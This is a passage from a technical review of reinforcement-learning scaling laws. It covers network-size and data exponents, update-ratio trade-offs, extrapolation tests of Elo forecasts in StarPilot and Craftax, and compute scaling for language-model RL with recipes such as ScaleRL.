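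where N₀, E₀, a and b are constants for the task, and 1/β = 1/a + 1/b. The left side shrinks as the agent improves. The term with N is the penalty for a finite network and the term with E is the penalty for finite experience, much as in Hoffmann's formula for language models. Compute is proportional to N × E, because the learner does a fixed amount of work for each transition. The best split of a budget makes a times the network penalty equal to b times the experience penalty, and it follows that the best network size grows as C^(b/(a + b)).

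On StarPilot's hard setting, the fit gives a = 0.453 and b = 0.533, so the exponent for network size is 0.54. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.5 times larger and training should use about 2.9 times as many transitions.

The same constants predict how much an agent gains from more experience with the same network, which is close to what adding workers does. If the network starts at the ideal size for the agent's compute budget, ten times as many transitions would raise intrinsic performance by a factor of 5.0, a hundred times as many by 9.2, and unlimited transitions by 12.3. No amount of extra experience would therefore make the agent better than one with an ideally sized network and about 12 times the original compute. Unlike in Ape-X, the learner's work in this calculation grows with the data. The calculation forecasts the diminishing returns from data more precisely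 than anything in the worker experiments, though its constants come from only three runs per network size.

### How well the law held

Hilton and colleagues tested the law in three settings. In the first, they trained agents for 200 million transitions on StarPilot and two other games from the same collection, CoinRun and FruitBot, each at easy and hard difficulty. In the second, they trained agents on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 for 13.6 to 82.6 billion transitions. The third was a toy task in which the agent labels a picture of a handwritten digit and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. All the runs used variants or close relatives of PPO, and the number of parameters varied by a factor of 512 in the main experiments on the smaller games and the digits. The law fitted the learning curves closely in all three settings when the fit excluded an early part of training.

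Two of the games have natural performance measures. In CoinRun, the score is 10 if the agent collects the coin and 0 otherwise, and the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance. Each tenfold increase cut the ratio by a factor of 2.5 to 3, so an agent that fails 10% of the time should fail about 4% of the time with ten times the compute. In Dota 2, TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, followed a similar law except at the highest ratings. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the rating has a ceiling. Two plausible formulas put it at 35 and 54, but there were too few strong agents to choose between the formulas. The predicted rating after another tenfold increase would depend heavily on that choice.

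The best network size grew with compute at rates that overlap with those of supervised learning:

| Task | Exponent for the best network size | Network growth when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Language, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 1.7 times |
| Language, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 1.4 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.62 and 0.63 | 1.5 times |
| Oware | 0.49 | 1.4 times |
| StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot | 0.40 to 0.65 | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
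| Dota 2, one against one | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| Labelling digits | 0.66 to 0.80 | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

The values vary widely among the games, but the two language studies disagree nearly as much despite training on similar text. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every field, but they consider their own results inconclusive. Like Kaplan's group, they took snapshots from long training runs instead of running a separate training schedule for each budget.

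The multiplying constants in these formulas differ far more than the exponents. With about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the fitted formulas give a recommended network size of about 2 million parameters for Dota 2 and about 160 million for language. Dota 2 and the simplest digit task have similar exponents, but a network of the same size needs about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2. Within supervised learning, small images need only about 20 times as much training as text. So the exponent from one game would not help much in choosing a network size for another.

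### Why distant rewards need more data

Hilton and colleagues think much of this gap comes from the task horizon, which is roughly how far into the future rewards count when the learner judges an action. They tested this on the digit task, where they could change the horizon without changing anything else. They set the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon. When h is 1, γ is 0 and the learner credits each label only with its own reward. When h is 256, γ is about 0.992 and the learner also credits the label with the rewards for hundreds of later digits, which the label did not affect.

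Those later rewards are pure noise. The variance they add to the gradient is proportional to h + 1/h − 2, which is 0 for h = 1, about 14 for h = 16 and about 30 for h = 32. The task also contributes variance that doesn't depend on h. Since averaging over more transitions reduces noise, the data needed should equal a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

The measured number of transitions needed to reach 99% accuracy closely matched a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. For example, if a task needed a million transitions plus 20,000 for each unit of horizon, doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 would raise the requirement from 2 million to 3 million, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 would nearly double the requirement, from 21 million to 41 million. The fit was worse for larger networks and for short horizons, where the data needed sometimes fell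 as the horizon grew. A longer horizon mainly changed how much training a network of a given size needed and changed the exponent little.

The experiment captures only part of what makes long tasks hard. Each picture in the digit task is independent of the last, so the agent never has to discover a sequence of actions, as it would have to in the forty-step corridor.

### Exponents that drift during training

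The digit task needed little enough compute to run with 20 random seeds, and Hilton and colleagues fitted the law separately to the early, middle and late periods of training. The exponent b, which governs the benefit of more experience, was clearly lower in the early and middle periods than in the late one, especially for short horizons. The exponents for the best network size are probably too low at the longest horizons, because the largest networks had not reached the frontier by the end of training.

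This makes it hard to forecast from small runs, because they resemble the early part of large ones. The errors also grow with compute, so using an exponent of 0.66 instead of 0.80 makes the recommended network about 2.6 times too small after a thousandfold increase. In the other games, leaving out the first sixty-fourth of training was enough for a good fit, but Hilton and colleagues did not rule out the same drift there.

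Hilton and colleagues apply these cautions to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors framework, which forecasts when transformative AI might arrive. The framework uses the human brain as a guide to the number of parameters and a scaling law to estimate how much compute would train a network of that size. Because it solves the law for compute, small differences in the exponent change the estimate greatly. A network a thousand times larger needs a million times more compute if the exponent is 0.5, about 5,600 times more if it is 0.8, and about 32 million times more if it is 0.4. All three values lie in the range they measured, and they advise against taking their precise exponents literally. They are more confident that the constants differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and they suggest comparing networks of different designs by the number of operations in a forward pass instead of by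 parameters.

### Self-play with perfect rules is the easiest case

Of these studies, only Jones's work on Hex tested forecasts against results outside the fit, using larger boards. Neumann and Gros extended their line to famous programs without training anything new, and Hilton and colleagues estimated how an infinitely wide network would learn StarPilot, which no one can check directly. Zheng and colleagues list all three among earlier work that did not validate its predictions, which understates what Jones did but is fair to the other two.

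Another objection is that board games are about the easiest place to find a smooth law. The rules are known exactly, so the search can look ahead without error. Every game ends in a result, and self-play always provides an equally strong opponent, so the agent never goes long without a useful signal. Games are also easy to generate. Neumann and Gros note that AlphaZero produces its own data without limit, while a robot has to collect its experience in the real world.

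The objection is partly valid for the Elo results but less so for the law for intrinsic performance, which also held in games without self-play or search. Those games still had fast, exact simulators, and Hilton and colleagues had picked three with relatively steady learning curves from a larger collection. In Oware and Checkers, the trend broke even though the agents had perfect rules and unlimited games, so easy conditions did not guarantee that the law held. None of these studies fitted a law in settings where rewards are rare or the simulator is wrong.

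## How well do laws fitted on small runs predict larger ones?

Obando Ceron, Sokar and colleagues wrote in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) that scaling laws "remain elusive" in reinforcement learning and that adding parameters often lowers an agent's final performance. They got better performance from larger networks by using a mixture of experts, a module that divides computation among several sub-networks.

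Much of the trouble arises because a Q-learning network supplies part of the target it trains on, so its errors can feed into later targets and grow until training breaks down. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several remedies that other groups found. These include layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range, and having the network predict probabilities for different ranges of return instead of a single number. Networks for goal-reaching tasks used to have only a few layers, but researchers have since gone as far as 1,000. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), cited in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), credits depth with new goal-reaching capabilities in its subtitle.

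Once large networks trained stably, researchers could fit laws on small runs and check them on larger ones.

### Trading data for compute

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, kept the network's size fixed and varied how often the learner updated it. They counted updates per transition, σ, which gives the replay ratio when multiplied by the batch size. They measured D, the number of transitions an agent needed to reach a chosen score, and fitted

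D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is the data an agent needs however much it reuses them, and β and α are constants. The computation for the same score is

compute = 10 × N × B × σ × D

where N is the number of parameters and B the batch size. The factor of 10 is the equivalent of five passes through the network, as for Ape-X, at about two operations per parameter each.

They tested the formulas on 12 simulated tasks, mostly robots that have to stand, walk or run. SAC, a standard off-policy method, learned four tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection. BRO, which uses a larger and more modern network, learned seven from DeepMind Control. Parallel Q-Learning, which Li and colleagues built for thousands of environments, learned one task with a robot arm. With the fitted constants, the formulas give the following trade-off, relative to one update per transition.

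| Updates per transition | Data (DeepMind Control) | Compute (DeepMind Control) | Data (OpenAI Gym) | Compute (OpenAI Gym) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

On the DeepMind Control tasks, making eight updates per transition reduces the data needed by 28% but takes 2.2 times as much compute. This is worthwhile for a real robot, where data are hard to collect, but not for a fast simulator.

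Raising σ, the number of updates per transition, from one to eight multiplies compute by less than eight, partly because the batch size should shrink. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size falls as σ^−0.47 on DeepMind Control and σ^−0.33 on OpenAI Gym, while the best learning rate falls as σ^−0.26 and σ^−0.30 respectively. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the rule gives a batch size of 560 at one update per transition and 208 at eight. Rybkin and colleagues reason that many updates with large batches make the network overfit the transitions in memory, while many updates with a high learning rate inflate its parameters and make new targets harder to fit. McCandlish and colleagues had used gradient noise to predict useful batch sizes, but here the critical batch size it implied hardly correlated with the best one.

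The same formula forecasts the gain from adding workers, a forecast that Horgan and colleagues did not have. If the learner makes a fixed number of updates per second, eight times as many workers cut σ, the number of updates per transition, to an eighth. Cutting σ from eight to one raises the data needed by a factor of 1.4 on DeepMind Control and 2.2 on OpenAI Gym. Because data arrive eight times faster, the agent reaches the same score 5.8 times faster on DeepMind Control and 3.6 times faster on Gym, provided the learner can process the larger batches at the same pace. At very low σ, the DeepMind Control formula implies that doubling the workers shortens training by only about 16%. Nobody has tested these forecasts by changing the number of workers, and Ape-X, with about 0.0015 updates per transition, was far outside the fitted range.

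Rybkin and colleagues also studied how to split a total budget between compute and data collection. They found that the best σ, the number of updates per transition, scales roughly as the budget to the power −0.53, or −0.57 for Parallel Q-Learning. With ten times the budget, the learner should therefore make between a quarter and a third as many updates per transition, so the amount of data should grow faster than the number of updates. This favors using more workers in larger projects, as long as simulation stays affordable.

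Their extrapolation tests withheld part of the results from each fit. For OpenAI Gym, they left out either the two values of σ that needed the most data or the two that needed the most compute. For the budget rule, they fitted results for lower target scores and held out the targets of 700 and 800 on a scale of 1,000. They also applied the rules for batch size and learning rate to values of σ outside the fitted range, where the rules beat settings tuned at a single σ. They report reliable extrapolation in all these tests, but they show it in charts and give no percentage error.

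The tests cover a limited range, since σ varied by a factor of 16 or 32 in most of them and the network's size never changed. Before measuring when an agent reached a score, Rybkin and colleagues also smoothed its learning curve into one that never falls. An agent that reached 700 and then got worse still counts as a success, so the law predicts when an agent first reaches a score, not whether it maintains it.

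### Splitting compute between the network and the updates

Fu and colleagues also widened the network, from 256 to 4,096 units per layer, and found that small networks could not use large batches effectively. In the narrowest networks, a larger batch lowered the error on transitions the learner had trained on but often raised it on transitions held back for testing. Wide networks tolerated much larger batches.

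They attribute this to the quality of the targets. A small network can't keep different situations apart, so an update for one distorts its estimates for others, and those estimates become later targets. A larger batch makes each update more precise, which pushes the network more firmly toward poor targets. To test this, they trained an extra network to match the main network's targets without influencing them. Even a large extra network made large errors on held-out transitions when a small main network produced the targets. A small extra network did quite well when the main network was large.

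Their rule for the batch size therefore has a factor for σ and a factor for network size, which levels off as the network grows. The rule's average error is 49%, but performance depends only weakly on the batch size. Agents with two to four times the recommended batch size needed 18% more data on average, and those with a sixteenth to an eighth of it needed 52% more. Using one batch size everywhere is still a bad idea, because the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes at eight updates per transition.

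For the data an agent needs, they added a term to the earlier law:

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

This law closely resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, with one penalty for too few updates and another for too small a network. Averaged over four tasks, the error was 10.0% on the settings used for the fit, 14.9% on settings between them and 18.0% on settings beyond them. An 18% error in the amount of data is about a quarter of a doubling, which is small enough for planning a project.

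The gains from following the law were similar in size. With the same compute, agents needed 26% more data than under the recommended split when all the extra budget went to updates, and 11% more when it all went to a larger network. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a larger network and a slightly higher σ, which gives most of the benefit without any fitting.

Both laws forecast how much data and compute an agent needs to reach a given score, not the score that a larger budget will bring. Rybkin's group deliberately avoided predicting scores, because they can be arbitrary, and used the budget as a stand-in.

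### Long tasks

These simulated robots earn rewards at nearly every step, and the laws may not carry over to tasks where the reward comes only after many steps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested long, repetitive tasks and found that performance levelled off as the network grew. Park also stated the objection in the title of an essay that year, *Q-learning Is Not Yet Scalable*.

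Small errors accumulate over a long chain of estimates. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 1,000 steps away, γ is 0.999, and each target is too high by 0.001. At the start of the task, the reward is worth 0.37 and the accumulated error is 0.63, which is larger than the reward's value. If each target used ten actual rewards before using an estimate, the chain would have 100 estimates instead of 1,000, and the error would shrink to about 0.06. Shortening the chain is one form of what Park's group calls horizon reduction. More workers would not help if they only supplied more transitions for the same chain of estimates.

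Neither Rybkin nor Fu varied the length of the task, so their results don't conflict with this objection. Their laws could hold at every length with much worse constants, or fail beyond some length, and their fits don't show which.

### A rating for a game with one player

Zheng and colleagues forecast performance itself, and they tested their forecasts further beyond the fitted range than the other groups did. They trained agents with A2C, the on-policy method in which the workers move in step, on two games that generate new levels automatically. One was StarPilot, and the other was Craftax, in which an agent collects items, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels.

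Zheng and colleagues replaced the average score with a form of Elo rating for games without an opponent. All agents played the same 1,024 levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won it, and a tie counted as half a win for each. For example, if agent A scores 30, 12 and 25 on three levels and agent B scores 28, 12 and 31, each has one win and one tie, so the result is even, although B's average is higher. They then found the ratings that best explained the win rates between all pairs, and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

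Like intrinsic performance, this rating depends only on the order of the scores, but it isn't defined in terms of compute, so larger runs can contradict a forecast of it. However, the same difference in average score can give different rating gaps in different games. Suppose one agent averages 20 points per level and another 22. If each agent's scores vary from level to level by about 10 points, independently of the other's, the better agent wins 56% of levels and leads by about 39 Elo points. If they vary by only 2 points, it wins 76% and leads by 200. The two games' slopes therefore reflect how noisy the scores are as well as how fast the agents improve.

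### Forecasts at ten and a hundred times the compute

In the first of two stages, Zheng and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate at seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, trying 196 combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size at each budget. The best result in such a search is partly luck, so they resampled the random seeds 1,000 times, noted the winning combination each time, and fitted power laws to all the winners. As a test, they used laws fitted on budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs to predict the best settings at 10¹⁷. The predicted settings scored nearly as well as the best ones found in the search, averaging 32.0 against 32.3 in StarPilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.

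In the second stage, they used these settings to train networks of many widths, with ten seeds each, at compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They measured a network's size by M, the number of operations needed to train it on one frame, so compute is M times the number of frames. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to the ratings and took its peak as the best M and rating. Laws fitted on budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs overestimated the best M at 10¹⁸ by 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax. In StarPilot, the oversized network's rating was still only 8 points below the best.

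For the ratings themselves, the fits are

Elo = 241 × log₁₀(FLOPs) − 3,186 in StarPilot

Elo = 224 × log₁₀(FLOPs) − 1,987 in Craftax

Both fits use only results up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The last column of the table gives each error in doublings of compute, using the slope of the same fit (about 73 points per doubling in StarPilot and 67 in Craftax).

| Game | Compute beyond the fit | Forecast | Result | Error | Error in doublings of compute |
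|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 | 0.6 |
| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,392 | 1,312 | +80 | 1.1 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 | 0.7 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 | 1.2 |

An 80-point error means the agent would win 39% of levels against an agent with the predicted rating, instead of 50%. The run with 10¹⁹ FLOPs reached a rating that the formula predicted for less than half that compute.

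By this measure, forecasts in supervised learning are no more accurate than Zheng's. When Videau and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula beyond the range it was fitted on, the errors were equivalent to between 0.7 and 1.5 doublings of compute under Kaplan's exponent. The two studies extrapolated over different ranges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests similar accuracy. A hundredfold extrapolation is also long for reinforcement learning. For language models, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports reliable forecasts up to twice the compute in mathematics and less steady ones in coding and planning.

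Both forecasts at 100 times the compute were too high, which may mean that the true curves bend. In StarPilot the error nearly doubled over the last tenfold increase, from 41 points to 80, as expected if the curve gradually flattens below a straight line. The Craftax result is more worrying because the best agent at 10¹⁸ FLOPs was above the line and the agent at 10¹⁹ was well below it. The last tenfold increase added 98 points, while the formula forecast 224.

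Part of the shortfall may come from the test. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, Zheng and colleagues trained only the configuration their laws recommended for each game, because a full search would have taken too much compute. At 10¹⁸, the recommended network size had scored 8 points below the best in StarPilot and 25 below in Craftax. If the gaps were the same at 10¹⁹, the best agents would still score about 70 and 55 points below the forecast. Even with the recommended size at both budgets, the Craftax score rose by only 123 points over the last tenfold increase in compute. Two games are too few to establish a bias, but a forecaster who extends these lines by another factor of 100 should expect to overshoot.

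Forecasting from small runs also takes a lot of compute. The search at 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run covered 196 combinations with five seeds each, using about 10²⁰ FLOPs per game. The ten runs at 10¹⁹ FLOPs used about as much. A forecast for a new game would require a similar search unless the constants carry over between games.

The average score extrapolated much worse than the rating. In StarPilot, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the average scores well up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, but its forecast at 10¹⁸ was further off than the rating's. In Craftax, the line didn't fit the small runs, and its forecast at 10¹⁸ was far off. This matches the simplified shooter, where steady progress in skill produced uneven jumps in score.

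Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their rating is relative to a closed group of agents and has no direct meaning in the task, which limits the usefulness of even the successful forecasts. A developer who needs to know whether an agent will finish a level, or how often a robot will fall, would learn little from a forecast rating of 2,267. The largest Craftax run set a record of 54.0%, against 20.6% for the previous best published result, and the rating law could not have predicted either number. The record run also used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion.

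### What a tenfold budget means in workers

Zheng and colleagues kept every rollout at 16 steps and changed the batch size by changing the number of parallel environments. Their law for the batch size is therefore also a law for the number of workers. For each tenfold increase in compute, the fitted exponents give these factors:

| Quantity | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, and so parallel environments | 2.5 | 1.8 |
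| Model cost per frame | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Frames collected | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Network updates | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Forecast gain in Elo | 241 | 224 |

In StarPilot, the number of environments was 32 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 256 at 10¹⁷ and 1,024 at 10¹⁹. The Craftax runs split each collection into four minibatches, so they used four times as many environments for the same batch size, rising from 512 to 8,192 over the same range.

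The 241 points are the combined gain from a larger network, more frames and more workers, and the workers' share can't be separated out. If a developer multiplied the environments by 2.5 and left the rest of the budget unchanged, the batch would be larger than is best for that budget, and the agent would probably do slightly worse.

The StarPilot formula predicts a gain of about 17 rating points from the 18% of extra network arithmetic in the Ape-X experiment, and the actual gains were surely larger. The formula describes agents whose compute budget is already well divided, whereas the oversized learner in Ape-X got too little data from 8 workers. Most of the gain therefore probably came from correcting this division. Such a gain can be large, but it ends once the budget is well divided, and each further step then requires more compute as well as more workers.

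### A stretch where the smaller network won

In the Craftax results, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. A smooth law does not show this irregularity. Someone who had stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ could reasonably have concluded that the network should shrink as the budget grows.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the game's rules are the cause. On most levels, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is always open, but it is in the middle of a mountain and hard to reach. Fighting is easier and brings rewards early, so the agent learns to fight first. Later it learns to reach the door, which gives a larger reward, and stops fighting because it no longer needs to. It replaces one skill with the other, so it needs no extra capacity during the change. A smaller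 network has the advantage for a while because the same compute lets it train on more frames.

The agents' recorded achievements fit this account. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, agents of both sizes hardly ever entered the dungeon, which lies below the first level, and progressed mainly by fighting better. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they entered the dungeon and avoided fights. Zheng and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture and did not change the game's rules to test it.

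They connect it to ray interference, the name Schaul and colleagues gave in 2019 to a problem in which one source of reward overwhelms the learning signal from another. The problem arises because the policy determines what data the learner sees. If 950 of 1,000 transitions come from fights and 50 from attempts to reach the door, the learner gets nineteen times as much practice at fighting and improves at it faster, so the policy favors fighting even more. More workers running the same policy would reproduce the same proportions.

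Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single scaling law for every environment, because the shape of the curve depends on how a game's rules and rewards fit together. They used only one algorithm, and they note that a different one might not show the same irregularity. Their case is stronger in principle than one example can show, because a task can be designed so that its score stays at zero until some arbitrary amount of compute, as in the forty-step corridor, and no law fitted below that point could forecast the jump. However, the exponents for network size were almost the same in StarPilot and Craftax (0.44 and 0.43), although the games and the networks differ greatly.

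It is hard to know whether small runs lie on the smooth part of the curve. Zheng and colleagues left the Craftax runs at 10¹⁴ FLOPs out of the fits for batch size and learning rate because they had seen the reversal, and they could recognize it as a local irregularity only by comparing it with larger runs. Similar irregularities may occur at higher compute. The record agent still missed almost half of the possible score in Craftax, and the weak gain between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs could be the start of a lasting slowdown or another point where the agent gives up one skill while learning the next.

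## Does the pattern hold when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law covers every environment, and answering mathematics questions with a language model is very different from playing StarPilot. Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning on language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3.

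### Generators, a checker and a trainer

A language model produces text one token at a time, so its policy is the probability it gives each possible next token. Developers first pretrain the model on a large stock of text, then use reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. One group of machines, the generators, runs the model to write many complete answers, called rollouts, to each problem. A checker scores each rollout, for example by comparing the final result with the stored one or by running a program against tests. Where no such check exists, developers can use a reward model, a second network that rates answers. Another group of machines, the trainers, updates the model from the scored rollouts and sends the new parameters back to the generators.

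Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative, which scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. Suppose the generators write 16 answers and 4 are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The trainers make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, usually with a limit like PPO's, past which changing a probability further doesn't improve the training objective. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update.

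The generators correspond to the workers, and the trainers to the learner. The trainers normally use each answer once (a replay ratio of about 1), so generating more answers also means more training. These experiments are therefore relevant to compute scaling in a way that Ape-X was not.

The generators' copy of the model also falls behind the trainers' copy, as in distributed game systems. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of handling this. In the first, the generators write enough answers for several updates, and the answers become outdated as the trainers work through them. In the second, the trainers send out each new version immediately, and the generators switch to it even in the middle of an answer. The second reached its best performance with considerably less compute because the machines were idle less. Their final recipe also weights each token by the capped ratio of its current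 probability to its old one, much as IMPALA did.

In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and 16 trained the model. By the rough count used for Ape-X, training on a token takes the equivalent of three passes through the network and generating it takes one, so the trainers would do about three quarters of the arithmetic on a fifth of the GPUs. Generation is slow because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next, whereas a trainer can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

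### Where the comparison with game workers breaks down

A game-playing agent usually starts from random behavior, while a pretrained model can already solve some of the problems. This makes exploration much easier, but only for problems within the model's reach. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all 16 answers will be wrong about 98% of the time, and the trainers will learn nothing from them. A problem the model never solves is like the forty-step corridor.

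Rollouts also take far more compute. Khatri and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters and allowed up to about 14,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter per token, one full-length answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, more than Zheng and colleagues' smallest training runs each took. This makes it much harder to add a million such workers than it was for Beukman and colleagues to add simulated robots.

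Finally, a game generates new situations as long as it runs, but someone has to supply a language model with problems and correct answers. Khatri and colleagues used a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, so spending more compute meant going through the same problems again. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the effect of such repetition by keeping the total amount of training fixed and repeating smaller sets of problems more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but with 100 the model overfitted. Problems also become less useful as the model improves, because when it always solves a problem, all its answers to that problem have zero advantage. Khatri and colleagues dropped a problem from later passes once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

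### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a training recipe that scales predictably, and called the result ScaleRL. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the training set, with 16 answers to each. The average share of correct answers is the pass rate R, and they fitted it with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

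where C is the compute spent so far. R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point. For a model that starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.8, the formula gives these pass rates:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Pass rate with B = 1 | Pass rate with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
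| 1/4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the results up to 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because the early rise follows a different pattern. The rest of the run stayed close to the forecast. A run with Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, also stayed close to the forecast when they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extrapolated to 45,000. They tested the variants of their recipe by fitting 8,000 hours and forecasting up to 16,000.

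The estimated ceiling on the pass rate depended heavily on the formula. A power law fitted to the same stretch of the largest run, from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, gave a ceiling of 1.0, or every problem solved. When the fit started at 5,000 hours instead, the power law gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases, and the actual pass rate leveled off near 0.65.

These forecasts were easier than the GPU-hours suggest. For the largest run, the fitted midpoint was 10,909 hours and the exponent 1.70. On that fit, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Even from a starting pass rate of zero, the second half of the run would have added only about three percentage points, so a forecast of no further change would have been nearly as accurate. The ceilings of three repeated runs of the standard recipe differed from their average by up to about 1.5 points, so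 the gain being forecast was not much larger than the noise. The remaining gain in the Scout test was larger, but still at most six points. The experiment gives good evidence that the plateau is real, but weaker evidence that anyone could have located it in advance. A harder test would fit only the data up to about the midpoint and forecast the rest.

The formula also can't predict a collapse, because its curve always rises when the ceiling is above the starting level. Several recipes did collapse. The team's first baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's recipe did so after 6,000. Khatri and colleagues trace this to answers that reached the length limit. When 10% to 15% of answers did so, performance usually fell and did not recover by itself. They claim predictability only for stable recipes. A developer has to run a new recipe to find out whether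 it is stable, although a rising share of answers that reach the limit gives some warning.

### Which choices raise the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues distinguish choices that change the ceiling from choices that change how fast the model approaches it. Their fitted constants show why the distinction matters when comparing short runs.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 answers per update, up to about 14,000 tokens each | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
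| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

If the smaller model starts at a pass rate of 0.2, the fitted curves put the standard run at 0.60 after 16,000 GPU-hours and the run with larger batches at 0.49. The larger-batch run catches up at about 45,000 GPU-hours and stays ahead after that. Using extra generators to make batches larger can therefore look wasteful for a long time, as Beukman and colleagues also found with simulated robots. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the compute, so no amount of extra reinforcement learning on the small model would have made up for its size.

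The distinction between choices that change the ceiling and choices that mainly affect speed is not sharp. Calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but removing this fix from the finished recipe hardly changed the small model's ceiling. Undoing any single component of ScaleRL left the ceiling within the margin of error and mostly made training slower. In their abstract, Khatri and colleagues list the streaming set-up among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in an appendix they call it one of the few that change the ceiling.

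Part of the difficulty is that the early comparisons used runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Even the finished recipe had achieved only about 70% of its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, so the ceilings in those comparisons were extrapolations. With runs this short, a recipe that improves slowly is easily mistaken for one with a low ceiling.

### A straight line through the middle of the curve

Other researchers have used a simpler formula, the log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the pass rate. This law can agree closely with the sigmoid over a limited range. In the example with B = 1, the pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.60 as compute goes from half the midpoint to twice the midpoint, a gain of ten points per doubling. Extending the log-linear law from these three results gives 0.70 and 0.80 after one and two more doublings, whereas the sigmoid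 gives 0.68 and 0.73.

A prominent log-linear result from 2026 comes from Meta's announcement of a model it sells. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the model, the first of a new series, on April 8, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company's claim that its reinforcement learning now delivers "smooth, predictable gains". According to a third-party summary, BestHub's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark*, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved in at least one of 16 attempts both rose log-linearly with training steps, and accuracy on a separate test set rose too. As these accounts relay it, the result describes how a run went. It doesn't show that Meta forecast the later part of the run from the earlier part, so it supports the second grade of predictability and not the third.

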